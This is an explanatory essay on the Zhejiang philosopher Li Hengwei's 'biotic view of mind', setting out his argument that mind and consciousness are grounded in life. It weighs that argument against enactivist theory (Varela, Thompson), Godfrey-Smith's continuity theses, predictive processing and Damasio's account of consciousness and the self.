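# Li Hengwei's thesis that mind and consciousness are grounded in life

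## Li Hengwei's work and the ideas it starts from

Li Hengwei (李恒威) is a philosopher at the School of Philosophy of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. He holds that mind and consciousness both belong to living things. In his view, explaining what a mind is requires explaining what life is and what a mind does for the creature that has one. He calls this position the biotic view of mind.

It goes against a common division of labour. Biologists study how bodies feed, grow and repair themselves; psychologists and philosophers study perception, memory and thought, often on the assumption that the body merely houses these activities and keeps them supplied with energy. From the 1950s on, many cognitive scientists went further and treated thinking as the processing of symbols, something brains happen to do and other hardware might do just as well. Li is one of a fair number of philosophers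 and scientists who think this was a mistake, and much of his material comes from two of them, the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson. (For consciousness and the self he also relies on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio.)

### Li's writings

Li seems to have come to the subject through phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the point of view of the person having it. The earliest dated entries under his name on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, are from 2007. One is a book in Chinese on the complexity of the "life-world", phenomenologists' term for the everyday world people live in before they theorise about it. Another is a paper in English, written with three co-authors, on how cognition develops from sensorimotor skill through mental imagery to language. Li and his co-authors argued there that representation,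 an inner stand-in for something outside, is necessary for cognition but not sufficient.

That claim is in slight tension with enactivism, the school he later drew from. Enactivists hold that cognition is the activity of an organism engaged with its surroundings, not the processing of inner symbols, and many of them would rather avoid representations altogether. Li nevertheless helped translate their founding text, *The Embodied Mind*, into Chinese. Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published the book in 1991, and Zhejiang University Press published the translation in 2010. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain, Cognition and Society*, name Li first among its translators.

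In 2016 he and Xiao Yunlong published "On the Continuity between Life and Mind" in Social Sciences in China. The book that gives the biotic view its name followed in 2023. Since then he has written more about technology. Li and Ruan's *Consciousness Study as the Next Threshold of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines what the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's theory of consciousness implies about AI. The 2026 piece by Luo and colleagues is a written conversation on brain-computer technology among six Zhejiang scholars, including Li, from economics, computing, brain science, medicine and philosophy.

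### The 2023 book

*The Biotic View of Mind and Issues of Posthuman Society* has an introduction and nine chapters. In their English-language review, *Posthuman Views of Mind in Life*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) sort the chapters into three parts.

Chapters 1 to 4 contain the theory. Li proposes to study the nature and functions of the mind from the standpoint of life's continuity, well-being, adaptation and evolution. To support this, he takes his account of life from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, and his account of knowledge as a tool for action from pragmatism. He also draws on predictive processing, the theory that an organism perceives and acts by predicting its input and reducing its prediction errors. Li keeps the representations of his 2007 paper but now treats them as instruments. In Liu and colleagues' summary, they matter for what they achieve, through action,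 in the service of life.

Chapters 5 to 8 cover intelligent machines, cyborgs and the societies that might follow the present one. Li distinguishes three versions of the cyborg by how closely the machine joins the body: people controlling machines from outside, the closer physical attachments that came out of the space programme, and devices wired to the brain and nervous system. He also matches three attitudes to technology with three possible societies. An "Industry 4.0" society results if people keep control of their tools, a cyborg society if they merge with the tools, and a society of the technological singularity if technology outgrows people. Which one arrives depends partly on the uncertainties of evolution and partly on what people choose to value.

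Chapter 9 is about the "two cultures", the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow's name for the divide between the sciences and the humanities. Li finds the same divide within cognitive science, between biology and phenomenology. He reviews three ways to bridge it: popularising science, uniting neuroscience with psychology and evolutionary biology, and spreading neuroscience into other fields. All three start from the sciences, and popularisation, as Liu and colleagues describe it, may even widen the divide. This is presumably why Li also asks whether the biotic view could help the two sides form a "third culture", since both have something to say about life.

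The review is friendly, and one of its writers, Da Dong, has the same name as Li's co-author on two 2017 reviews and is probably the same person. This doesn't make the description of the chapters less trustworthy, but it does give the reviewers' praise for the book as "groundbreaking" less weight.

Li takes his pairing of biology with phenomenology directly from Varela. In *Life and mind*, a talk given at the Sorbonne in Varela's memory, Thompson (2004) recalled that he and Varela had meant *The Embodied Mind* to bring about a steady exchange between laboratory research and disciplined description of lived experience. He thought researchers had taken up the book's ideas about the body but had not yet absorbed that central theme.

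### What makes a thing alive

Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana developed the theory of autopoiesis in the early 1970s to explain what all living things have in common without just listing features such as growth and movement. Thompson reduces their answer to three criteria: there must be a boundary, the boundary must contain a network of molecular reactions, and this network must produce and regenerate both itself and the boundary. Liu and colleagues use a slightly longer version from Thompson's later work, in which the boundary must also be semipermeable, letting some substances through and stopping others.

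A living cell meets all of these conditions. Its membrane admits nutrients and releases waste while holding the rest together. Chemical reactions inside the cell turn the nutrients into its parts, including the molecules of the membrane and the enzymes that keep the reactions running. The membrane in turn keeps the ingredients close enough for the reactions to continue. A virus does not meet them, because an infected cell built its coat and nothing going on inside the virus could replace it.

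Thompson holds that the three criteria are necessary and sufficient for the organisation of minimal life. They do not include genes, reproduction or natural selection, so a cell that could never divide would still count as alive. Li's definition of the biotic view does include evolution and adaptation, so he needs more than autopoiesis to complete it.

A self-producing cell keeps its organisation only by continually replacing the matter it consists of, so it would die if it stopped exchanging matter with its surroundings. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose analysis of metabolism Li also draws on, called this condition "needful freedom". An organism doesn't depend on any particular set of atoms, because it keeps replacing them, but for the same reason it always needs new ones. Jonas took this to mean that every organism has an interest in continuing to exist. Thompson accepts Jonas's description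 and adds an explanation that Jonas lacked, which is that a system with an autopoietic organisation can only stay in existence by exchanging matter in this way.

### From a bacterium to a point of view

Maturana connected these ideas directly to the mind in 1970, when he wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition", with or without a nervous system. Interpreters still disagree about whether he meant that living and cognition are the same thing or only that everything alive has cognition. Varela came to prefer saying that living is sense-making. An organism makes sense of its surroundings when it treats the things around it as good or bad for its own continuation.

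The standard example is a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction. The cell tumbles at random until it points in a direction where its exposure to sugar rises, then swims forward by rotating its flagella together like a propeller. Receptors in its membrane detect the sugar, so the cell's movement depends on what it senses and also changes what it senses next, in a loop that helps the cell maintain itself.

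Thompson points out that sucrose is a real feature of the water, with a molecular structure that doesn't depend on bacteria, but is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Varela said that an organism's world has a "surplus of significance" compared with the physical and chemical environment. The phrase need only mean that some things in the water matter to the bacteria.

From here Thompson builds a chain of five steps:

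1. Life is autopoiesis, as the three criteria define it.
2. An autopoietic system is an individual. Its processes depend on one another in a closed circle, and this marks it off as a self, in the form of a living body.
3. Where there is such a self there is also a world that belongs to it, made up of the things it can interact with.
4. That world is the sense the organism makes of its environment, a place with things to approach and things to avoid.
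5. Sense-making amounts to cognition, in the minimal meaning of perceiving and acting in ways that keep the organism going.

The "self" in this argument is minimal and needs no memory, reflection or idea of itself. The bacterium has a point of view only in the sense that some things around it are better or worse for it, and nobody could describe that difference without mentioning the bacterium. This seems right, and it is less trivial than it looks, because a stone has no such point of view, as nothing is food or poison for it.

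The argument depends mostly on its last step. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that calling life cognitive confuses cognition with adaptation, since a bacterium can be well fitted to its surroundings without knowing anything about them. Thompson replied that adaptation is a background condition that every living thing meets as long as it holds together, whereas sense-making is the activity that maintains this condition. His reply shows that the two ideas differ, but not that sense-making deserves to be called cognition, which was the other half of Boden's complaint. That disagreement is partly about how to use a word, and even enactivists are divided on it. Oest (2024), in *Life-mind continuity*, a study of how philosophers classify claims of this kind, notes that Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo accept sense-making in all organisms but reserve cognition for those with a nervous system.

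Having a point of view does not imply having feelings, either. The biologist Lynn Margulis believed that cells can be conscious, and the phenomenologist Maxine Sheets-Johnstone credits bacteria with a rudimentary bodily consciousness. Thompson took their proposal seriously in 2004 but did not accept it, arguing that sense-making shows that an organism is autonomous and engaged with its environment, but not necessarily that it is conscious. In his 2007 book he held that sentience, the capacity to feel, arose later in evolution, with nervous systems. Oest reports that he has since revised that view. Anyone who wants to ground consciousness in life, as Li does, therefore has to add something to the account of the bacterium.

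Varela and Thompson mainly offer a new way to put the question of consciousness. The usual "hard problem" asks how a physical process could give rise to experience. Thompson suggests replacing "physical" with "bodily" and asking how a living body, the kind biologists study, can also be a body that somebody lives and feels from within. He calls this the body–body problem. He argues that the gap between the two halves of the question is no longer absolute, because both now refer to life. A sceptic can still ask why any living body feels anything at all, and Thompson does not claim that the new wording answers this. He treats the emergence of a living subject from a living thing as the matter to investigate.

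### Three ways for life and mind to be continuous

Writers on this topic often say that mind is "continuous" with life, but they mean several things by it. The three usual definitions come from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote them in 1994 while comparing Herbert Spencer and John Dewey. Oest quotes or paraphrases all three definitions.

*Weak continuity* is the view that "anything that has a mind is alive", in Godfrey-Smith's words, but that some living things have no mind. On this view, cognition is one of the activities of living systems, as flight is.

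*Strong continuity* holds that "life and mind have a common abstract pattern or set of organizational properties", and that the properties characteristic of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. On this view, mind is "literally life-like".

*Methodological continuity* is the claim that, to understand the mind, researchers must understand the role it plays within whole living systems.

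The labels "weak" and "strong" are misleading because they suggest that accepting the strong thesis means accepting the weak one. Oest argues that deciding which things have life or mind does not settle which properties make up each category, or vice versa. Weak continuity requires anything with a mind to be alive, but strong continuity, read literally, does not. If the pattern really is abstract, a nonliving machine might have it too.

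Thompson's own version is broader than any of the three. In *Mind in Life or Life in Mind*, Wheeler (2011) begins his discussion of Thompson with a statement of "deep continuity" that is close to Godfrey-Smith's strong thesis, in which life and mind share principles of organisation. But in *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson also maintains that where there is life there is mind, and he extends the continuity to experience as well as cognition.

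That probably explains why Liu and colleagues, in their review of Li's book, cite Godfrey-Smith for the three theses but define strong continuity as the claim that life is both necessary and sufficient for mind. Godfrey-Smith's strong thesis does not include that claim. His three theses can all be true together, but the reviewers' version of strong continuity contradicts his weak thesis because it implies that everything alive has a mind.

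The reviewers class the biotic view as strong continuity in their sense. Li's definition, as they report it from the first page of the book, reads more like the methodological thesis, because it recommends a standpoint for studying the mind and leaves open which creatures have minds. The difference matters a great deal in assessing Li. A methodological thesis is justified if it leads to better psychology. But if life is sufficient for mind, then a bacterium swimming towards sugar has one, and Li needs to argue for that.

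## Li's argument that mind is a form of life

Li's book draws on many theories, but the argument for the biotic view that runs through them is fairly short. Liu and colleagues present it in pieces, some in their summary of the book and some in their defence of it, so these steps are closer to their wording than to Li's:

1. A living thing continually produces itself through metabolism, and it regulates its own internal state.
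2. Its activities ultimately serve to keep this self-regulating balance intact, which makes the balance its highest biological value.
3. A living thing therefore has a purpose of its own, one that no designer or user gave it.
4. Perception and action evolved together because they serve that purpose in an uncertain environment.
5. Mind consists of activities like these, so mind is an activity of life.

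Most biologists would accept the first step, and the fourth is plausible evolutionary history. The other three need more defence, because the second and third draw conclusions about value and purpose from facts about chemistry, and the fifth draws a conclusion about what minds are from what they are for.

### From staying alive to having a purpose

The first step joins self-production to self-regulation, and Li needs both. Wheeler, following Ezequiel Di Paolo, explains why. A system that only produces itself either survives a disturbance or falls apart. For things to go better or worse for it by degrees, it must in some way monitor its own condition and adjust its behaviour accordingly, which Di Paolo calls adaptivity. The bacterium that swims towards sugar has this capacity, but a candle flame, which keeps itself going by drawing in air, does nothing to correct a shortage of it. Homeostasis,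 the regulation that keeps a body's internal state within the range in which it can live, gives Li something close to adaptivity, so he can say that more sugar is better for the cell than less, which is value in a thin sense. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, grants that there is still a gap between responding to value and feeling it.

Calling the balance the *highest* value is harder to defend. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it enters fresh water, burns up its own muscle swimming upriver, spawns and dies. None of this maintains its internal balance. An evolutionary biologist would say that the salmon's behaviour serves reproduction, and that natural selection favours self-regulation only to the extent that it helps an animal leave offspring.

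Liu and colleagues don't describe the goal consistently either. Besides balance, they mention well-being and prosperity, and in their passage on pragmatism they say life's overarching goal is to adapt to a wider range of stimuli and environments. An animal exploring unfamiliar ground pursues that goal at some risk to its balance. Li could accept a longer list of values, which would account for the salmon, but he would then need evolution to explain where the added values come from, because autopoiesis does not include reproduction.

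The idea that organisms have purposes of their own goes back at least to 1790, when Immanuel Kant called organisms "natural purposes." Thompson later rebuilt the idea using autopoiesis. The parts of a watch exist for the sake of one another, but the watchmaker decided what the watch was for. The parts of a cell also make one another, so nobody outside the cell has to supply its purpose.

Not everyone who accepts the theory of autopoiesis accepts this. Maturana and Varela originally held that living things have no purposes, and that talk of purpose belongs to the observer's description of them. Villalobos and Ward, in *Living systems*, conclude that Maturana's approach is internally consistent, but that enactivists run into a tension when they describe living things as directed at their environment. The tension may arise because the processes that depend on one another in a closed circle are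 all inside the cell, whereas being directed at sugar relates the cell to something outside it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked Thompson why we can't see an organism both as the source of its own activity and as a device that turns inputs into outputs. Thompson (2011), in *Reply to Commentaries*, agreed that we can, though he thinks the input-output view hides patterns that come from the organism's own dynamics. He even allows that whether a system counts as self-governing depends partly on the interests of whoever is studying it. This concession is awkward for anyone who wants purposes to be plain facts about organisms, but Li needs only a modest kind of purpose. Some changes make it harder for a cell to keep itself going, whether or not anyone studies the cell, and that seems to be enough for his third step.

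### Representations as tools

Li's pragmatism enters the argument at the fourth step. An animal that sees water, remembers where it is and plans a route there stays thirsty until it walks to the water and drinks. For Li, perceiving and planning serve a biological purpose only as parts of a loop that ends in action. For this reason, Liu and colleagues describe organisms as gradually evolving sensorimotor loops, with cognition and action forming an inseparable whole.

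This lets Li keep internal representations while drawing on a school that mostly distrusts them. He needs them because predictive processing is a theory about models. In the version Liu and colleagues take from the book, an organism's model covers what things are around it, how to respond to them, and what it will sense while responding. The organism uses the model to predict what is about to happen. If the prediction fails, Li writes, life must either act to change the situation or adjust the model.

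Suppose a blackbird has learned that a certain bramble has ripe berries. Its model includes the berries, the act of pecking them and the soft, sweet fruit that should follow. One morning the bird pecks a berry that is hard and sour, contrary to its prediction. It can remove this error by acting, hopping to the sunny side of the bramble, where the fruit is ripe and the next peck brings the sweetness it predicted. Or it can revise its model to expect sour berries from this bramble, so that the next one does not surprise it.

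Both solutions remove the error, but only the first feeds the bird. A blackbird that only revised its model would starve, even if it learned to predict its own hunger very accurately. Critics of predictive processing make a similar point when they ask why an animal doesn't stay in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that a body also "expects" to be fed and warm, and an animal cannot revise those expectations and survive. Li's view fits this answer well. According to Liu and colleagues, the whole predictive system exists only to help life reach its goals, so an animal's needs determine which errors it can resolve by revising its model and which require it to act.

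This is probably the most attractive part of Li's position, though the explanation rests more on the organism's needs than on the theory of prediction. Liu and colleagues introduce predictive processing as a theory about humans, "or generally higher organisms", but a few lines later they describe "life" in general as making predictions. A bacterium that compares the sugar it senses now with the sugar it sensed a moment ago may be making a very simple prediction, but that needs an argument, as does the claim that plants and fungi make predictions.

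Predictive processing does not show that a mind has to be alive either. Oest cites Wanja Wiese and Karl Friston, who work within the same family of theories and hold that strong continuity does not make life necessary for mind.

Liu and colleagues are more impressed, and their review contains no objections to the book. They call the biotic view a grand unifying concept and say that it "seamlessly integrates" theories of life, the embodied mind, enactive cognition, predictive processing and homeostasis. "Seamlessly" is too generous, since, as Oest notes, researchers still question whether Friston's framework and enactivism are compatible. The reviewers also credit Li with a naturalistic foundation for the study of mind, and say that only a naturalistic stance can get past souls and dualism. Even if that is so, the stance doesn't have to be Li's, because people who think that minds are computations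 in brains don't believe in souls either.

### Which kind of continuity Li needs

Even if the first four steps are right, and perception, representation and prediction all evolved because they served living things, it doesn't follow that only living things can have minds, or that all living things do. Wings evolved because flying helped animals to survive, but aeroplanes fly without being alive, and many living things don't fly. The four steps do support Godfrey-Smith's methodological thesis, because a psychologist who ignores what minds do for organisms is likely to misunderstand minds.

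The reviewers attribute a good deal more than this to Li when they define strong continuity as the claim that life is both necessary and sufficient for mind. These are separate claims, and they commit him to different things:

| Claim | Do all bacteria have minds? | Could a nonliving thing have a mind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding mind requires understanding its role in living systems | Left open | Left open |
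| Life is necessary for mind | Left open | No |
| Life is sufficient for mind | Yes | Left open |
| Life and mind share an abstract pattern | Depends on the pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The last row is Godfrey-Smith's strong continuity, and he added to the confusion about it. In 1994 he reasoned that if the pattern of mind includes the pattern of life, anything that thinks "must have a lot of what it takes to be alive". Oest objects that a system could have a lot of what it takes without being alive, because the features it shares with organisms could be necessary for life but not sufficient for it. Godfrey-Smith later explained that he had meant a version of strong continuity that implies weak continuity.

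Li would have to say more about the shared pattern to establish either of the reviewers' two claims. If a mind requires the pattern, and everything that has the pattern is alive, then everything with a mind is alive. If life requires the pattern, and the pattern is enough for a mind, then everything alive has a mind. Oest works through combinations like these but is wary of them. Life and mind could occur in exactly the same places for reasons unrelated to shared properties, such as accidents of the environment. So even if every mind ever found belonged to a living thing, this would not show that being alive is what makes a mind possible.

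Li's argument that computers lack minds relies on the claim that life is necessary for mind, but not on the claim that life is sufficient. The second claim also requires him to defend the view that bacteria have minds. When Liu and colleagues defend the biotic view in their own words, they claim only that mind is essentially a phenomenon of living things and that understanding it requires understanding life, and Li would lose very little by doing the same.

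### Is self-production the right place to start?

The published criticism most directly relevant to these steps addresses the school Li draws on and does not name Li. The abstract of *Whether Life Understanding is Helpful for Mind Understanding* (2021), a paper in the Chinese *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, contains three criticisms of autopoietic enactivism, the branch of enactivism that starts from self-production.

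Autopoiesis may be too complex to be the basic property that life and cognition share. Thompson says that nervous systems, immune systems and insect colonies are autonomous, meaning that their processes depend on one another and mark the system off as a unit, but that none of them is autopoietic, since none is a bounded network of molecules producing itself. Wheeler argues that autonomy and adaptivity together already account for sense-making, so the physical boundary that a cell makes for itself adds nothing to the explanation of mind.

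Thompson answers that what matters is how the molecular processes keep one another going, not the boundary as such, and that a nervous system consists of cells with this organisation. That is true, but it leaves open whether a mind could exist without any living parts. Thompson is unsure, but he leans towards thinking that it could not, because an autonomous agent would have to produce and regulate its own sensors and effectors, and it is hard to see how anything could do that without something like a metabolism. In his *Précis of Mind in Life*, he writes with similar care that "mind in its most articulated forms belongs to life". Li therefore cannot simply borrow the claim that life is necessary for mind from Thompson, who holds it with a reservation.

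The 2021 paper's second objection is that the step from autopoiesis to cognition is doubtful, which is close to Boden's point about confusing cognition with adaptation. This objection applies to Li's fifth step as much as to Thompson's work.

The third complaint is about phenomenology. Jonas found tensions in human existence, such as those between freedom and necessity or being and not-being, and then found counterparts to them in metabolism. According to the 2021 paper, this is an argument from analogy, and such arguments are unsound. Jonas's wording gives the critics some support, since he wrote that "we impute concern" to a thing that keeps itself in existence by constant regeneration, and imputing is something observers do.

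Analogy still provides some evidence. People conclude that dogs feel pain partly because dogs resemble them in anatomy and behaviour. But a bacterium resembles a person in far fewer ways, so the inference is much weaker. Li draws on Jonas too, but his five steps never appeal to human experience, and he can do without the analogy if he keeps to the modest sense of purpose.

The paper traces all these problems to a tension between two ways of studying the mind. The biogenic approach starts from the biology of simple organisms and works upwards, while the anthropogenic approach starts from human minds and looks for simpler versions elsewhere. Li can't avoid this tension entirely, because he wants to combine biology and phenomenology in a single view.

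### Life before mind

Wheeler's main objection is that Thompson has ruled out the most plausible kind of continuity between life and mind. The claim that mind is an enriched form of life naturally suggests that living things began without minds, and that a few acquired them as some of their properties grew more elaborate. Thompson cannot accept this because *Mind in Life* defines cognition as sense-making and life as autopoiesis plus cognition. On these definitions, nothing could have been alive before there was cognition, and evolution could only add to something already mental. Wheeler finds this uncomfortably close to panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. He says it throws "a cloak" over the problem of how minds began.

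He sketches an alternative that uses the ideas of information and representation, which Thompson mostly avoids. Whether a Mississippi alligator's egg produces a male or a female depends on the temperature of the nest, so genes alone do not determine the sex. Wheeler thinks genes can still carry coded instructions, just as a computer program does even though it needs a working operating system to run.

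Wheeler sees the same arrangement in intelligent behaviour. One driver gets to San Jose by remembering the route, while another picks the right road and follows the signs, which supply what the first driver had to remember. In both the egg and the second driver, something coded inside the organism produces part of the result and the surroundings contribute the rest. Life and mind therefore share a pattern, even if genes don't have minds. The sketch has weak points, and Wheeler concedes that genes may code only for proteins and not for whole traits. But it shows that one can accept strong continuity without attributing minds to bacteria. Li, who accepts representations, could adopt this account more easily than Thompson could.

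Thompson first responded by accepting the conclusion that life is mind and mind is life, subject to his doubt about whether autonomy requires autopoiesis. He rejected the charge of panpsychism, arguing that a wave or a soap bubble holds together as an individual but does not adjust how it interacts with its surroundings according to any norm. This seems fair, since on his view only living things have minds, but it doesn't answer Wheeler's complaint about origins.

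He also denied that enrichment means adding mind to life from outside. He argued that the complex forms of sense-making that evolve later change the simpler ones, so human culture, for example, affects nearly every part of human metabolism.

Thompson's more important reply was to change his wording. If he were writing the book again, he would say that living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. A single cell would then make sense of its surroundings without cognition, at least in the phenomenologists' sense of the word, which involves being directed at an object as one thing with many aspects. Thompson presents this as a clarification that does not mark a clean break in nature. But he concedes more than he suggests, because the new wording allows for life without cognition, which is the view Wheeler already found natural.

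Li could adopt the new wording with little change to his argument. Bacteria would have purposes, and some things would be good or bad for them, but they would not yet have minds. Minds would appear later, with the more elaborate perception and action of his fourth step. He would still need a separate argument that only living things can have minds.

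## Consciousness and the self in Li's reading of Damasio

If bacteria have purposes but no minds, Li still has to explain how some living things became conscious. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, has argued since the 1990s that consciousness arises from the regulation of the body. Like Li, he starts from homeostasis, but he then considers what brains add to it.

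Liu and colleagues never mention Damasio in their review of Li's 2023 book, but they describe life as a self-regulating system whose balance is its highest biological value. Biological value is one of Damasio's central ideas. According to *Core-self and affective-self*, part of a paper on the Open MIND website, animals value food, shelter and safety from predators largely because these keep their bodies in the range where they can survive. It groups Damasio with the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp because both hold that emotion and homeostasis are essential to how the brain generates a sense of self. Li draws on Panksepp in his account of how life began and evolved. So Li's view clearly resembles Damasio's, but readers of the review have to infer how much of Damasio's detailed theory he accepts.

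### From a regulated body to a life story

The human body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, mostly without the person noticing. To help with this, the brain needs up-to-date information about the body. Structures such as the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the insula map the state of the internal organs, the body's chemistry, its balance and its muscles. Damasio calls this constantly changing set of maps the protoself, which in his early theory is not yet conscious.

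Consciousness begins when something changes the maps. The philosopher Gonzalo Munévar (2015) divides this part of the theory into three stages in *Damásio, jaźń i świadomość*, the Polish version of a 2014 paper. The brain forms an image of an object, which can be a sound or a smell as well as a sight. It also registers how the object has changed the body's internal state. Then it forms a second-order pattern that relates the object to the change and represents the organism as the one perceiving the object.

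Suppose a woman hears a dog bark behind her. Her brain maps the bark, and it also maps the jump in her heart rate and the tightening of her shoulders. On Damasio's theory, she becomes conscious of the bark when her brain relates the two maps, so that the bark is something happening to her. Neither map alone would make her conscious of anything.

Damasio calls this core consciousness. The core self that comes with it exists only here and now and doesn't depend on language, reasoning or ordinary memory. If the woman remembers that a dog bit her when she was nine and decides to take another street tomorrow, she is using extended consciousness, which relates the bark to her past and her expected future. The self at this level, the autobiographical self, is a fairly stable collection of facts about one person. Extended consciousness requires core consciousness, but not the other way round.

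Damasio and Kaspar Meyer suggest that the posteromedial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain's midline, helps to produce the second-order pattern. It has connections with almost all of the cortex, and most of them are two-way. Damasio and Meyer also note that people with impaired core consciousness usually have damage or altered metabolism in midline structures like this one.

### Joining the brain to the cell

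Damasio's levels build fairly naturally on the minimal self that Li takes from Varela and Thompson. Both accounts begin with a body that has to keep itself going, and in both the first kind of self needs no reflection. But the minimal self of a bacterium is the whole cell, which its own processes mark off from its surroundings, while Damasio's protoself is a set of maps inside an animal, so it represents a self-maintaining body without being one.

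Many enactivists would object to Damasio's maps, but Li has no reason to. He treats representations as tools that serve life, and a map of the body that helps to regulate the body is a clear example. Another Chinese interpretation of Damasio, Liu Xiaoqing and Fan Zi'an's *An Analysis of Damasio's Theory of Life Evolution* (2024), comes close to this view. It describes the body as the material carrier of emotion, feeling, mind and consciousness, and these as means by which the body preserves itself.

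Damasio's work helps Li bring biology and phenomenology together in a way that research on bacteria can't, because it covers both. An observer can judge whether someone is conscious from wakefulness, attention and purposeful behaviour, while the three stages are meant to explain why experiences seem to the person to be their own. Researchers can also scan a person's brain and ask what the person is experiencing, whereas with a bacterium they can only observe behaviour.

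### Does consciousness need a self?

Munévar thinks Damasio ties consciousness too closely to the self. He says Damasio's theory can't explain some conscious states, such as dreaming and locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake and aware but almost completely paralysed. He argues that in both states, an object can't affect the organism's representation of itself in the way the theory requires.

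This seems hasty. A nightmare can make a sleeper's heart race, and a paralysed patient's brain still receives information about the blood and internal organs. The protoself maps these as well as the muscles. Munévar also mentions people who become so absorbed in music that they stop thinking about themselves. Damasio could reply that the core self doesn't involve thinking about oneself.

His examples of the opposite case, in which the second-order pattern seems to occur without consciousness, are harder to answer. A person may find a stranger trustworthy almost at once without being able to list the cues behind that impression. The brain has registered the stranger and the stranger's effect on the body, and has used the connection between them, yet the person may not be aware of having reacted. If the second-order pattern was present, it did not make the reaction conscious. Damasio can say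 that the pattern was absent, but then he needs a way to detect it without first knowing whether the person was conscious of the reaction.

Munévar and Matthew Cole also scanned 13 people while they answered questions about themselves, their best friends and Bill Gates, such as whether each was kind. Comparing the answers about oneself with those about the friend showed a difference in part of the posteromedial cortex, as Damasio would expect. Comparing oneself with Gates showed the largest difference in the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies further forward. Comparing the friend with Gates produced nearly the same pattern, but weaker. So the brain region that seems to handle the self depends on whom the experimenters compare it with. This is a good reason to distrust simple maps of the self, but it is hardly relevant to core consciousness, because judging one's own kindness depends on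 the autobiographical self.

Cases of amnesia raise a separate problem for the autobiographical self. The psychologist Stanley Klein described patients who could no longer form memories of events in their lives but could still describe their own personalities accurately. Some had changed in character after an injury and described their new character correctly. Munévar concludes that the self can't consist of memories of events. Because Damasio defines the autobiographical self as a collection of facts, he could give general knowledge about oneself a larger part in it, but that would make it less autobiographical.

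Munévar himself proposes starting from evolution. Every organism has to distinguish itself from other things, and most of what brains do is unconscious, so the self is probably mostly unconscious too. He adds that a self, if there is one, must differ from anyone's sense of it, just as an elephant differs from somebody's perception of it.

Li can accept most of this. An organism that marks itself off from its surroundings is very close to the minimal self already in his account, and he could say that an animal is a self long before it has any sense of being one. But this solution makes Damasio's neural account less useful to him, because it can still describe how an animal keeps track of itself, but Li would need something else to explain why doing so should involve experience.

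### Feelings at the bottom

In his later work, Damasio looks for that explanation in feelings. Cooperman (2026), in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, an essay on Damasio's book *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, reports that he now finds the root of consciousness in hunger, thirst, heat, cold, well-being, malaise, pleasure and pain. In Damasio's words, such feelings "unequivocally point to an owner". Hunger belongs to somebody even without a barking dog or any other outside object. This also makes dreaming and paralysis easier to explain, since people in both states can feel their bodies.

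Damasio uses anatomy to explain how a body comes to feel. In *How Do We Make Sense of the Meaning of Consciousness?*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Feeling & Knowing*, he points out that the nervous system lies entirely inside the body it senses, so the two can affect each other directly. A brain that senses a racing heart can slow it down, whereas seeing a tree does nothing to the tree. Damasio concludes that feelings are "hybrids, at home in both body and brain," rather than ordinary perceptions of the body.

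However, the same two-way signaling between body and brain also controls blood pressure, without anyone feeling it happen. Sensors in the arteries signal to the brainstem, which adjusts the heart and blood vessels. Cooperman, explaining Damasio's view, writes that feelings like hunger have to be conscious because otherwise people could not act on them. But the body can correct some problems without feeling, as it does with blood pressure. Hunger may be different because an animal has to choose whether to hunt now, wait until dark or eat something it dislikes. This plausibly explains what feelings are useful for, but it assumes that flexible choice requires feeling.

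### Whether all living things feel

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška make the same assumption about single cells. They argue that the first organisms needed flexible behaviour because fixed reflexes alone could not have kept them alive in a changing environment, and that flexible behaviour requires feeling. In his 2022 paper, Thompson asks why flexible behaviour should require feeling. If self-regulation without feeling can explain what a bacterium does, attributing feelings to it adds nothing to the explanation.

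Reber and Baluška also have some evidence from anaesthetics. Drugs that make people unconscious also stop plants and some single-celled organisms, including paramecia, from responding to their surroundings. This is limited evidence that these organisms feel, because anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, and a paramecium that stops responding may have lost only its ability to respond.

Thompson uses the term biopsychism, which he takes from the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel, for the position that every organism can feel. He asks only whether being alive is enough for feeling, and leaves aside whether anything nonliving could feel. Feeling, for him, means experiencing something as pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral, which is more than reacting to it.

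Varela seems to have changed his answer. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, he said that an amoeba distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't. He was willing to call this sentience, but added that there was "no consciousness of pain or pleasure". In 2002 he and Andreas Weber wrote of a "subjective dimension even for the simplest organisms". Thompson observes that they never explained why an organism that pursues its own good must also experience anything.

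He then builds the best argument he can for them. In this argument, an organism that maintains itself and adjusts to danger engages in sense-making. Sense-making involves being drawn towards things and repelled by them, which involves feeling the pull or the push. Since even the simplest cell makes sense of its surroundings, it must also feel.

The argument is valid, but the middle step assumes most of what it should prove. "Drawn towards" can describe a movement or an experience. A bacterium swimming towards sugar moves towards it, but this behaviour doesn't show that it feels any attraction. Thompson thinks one can make a plausible case for biopsychism, but that a gap remains between responding to value and feeling it.

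He also finds the opposite case, that animals are the only living things that feel, inconclusive. If neuroscientists discovered exactly how a mouse's brain produces pain, they still wouldn't know whether that was the only way to produce feeling. Even so, the two positions don't seem equally likely. People have much better evidence that mice feel than that bacteria do, and failing to rule out feeling in bacteria is not a reason to believe in it.

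### Where Li could draw the line

Damasio gives a firmer answer than Thompson. He writes that bacteria are remarkably intelligent and have a form of cognition, but he does not think they have minds ("No, they do not, I believe") or consciousness. Bacteria manage their lives through what he calls non-explicit competences, abilities built into their molecular processes. Minds work with images, the patterned representations that brains make of the world and the body. Humans have both kinds of intelligence, but the older, non-explicit kind is hidden from them.

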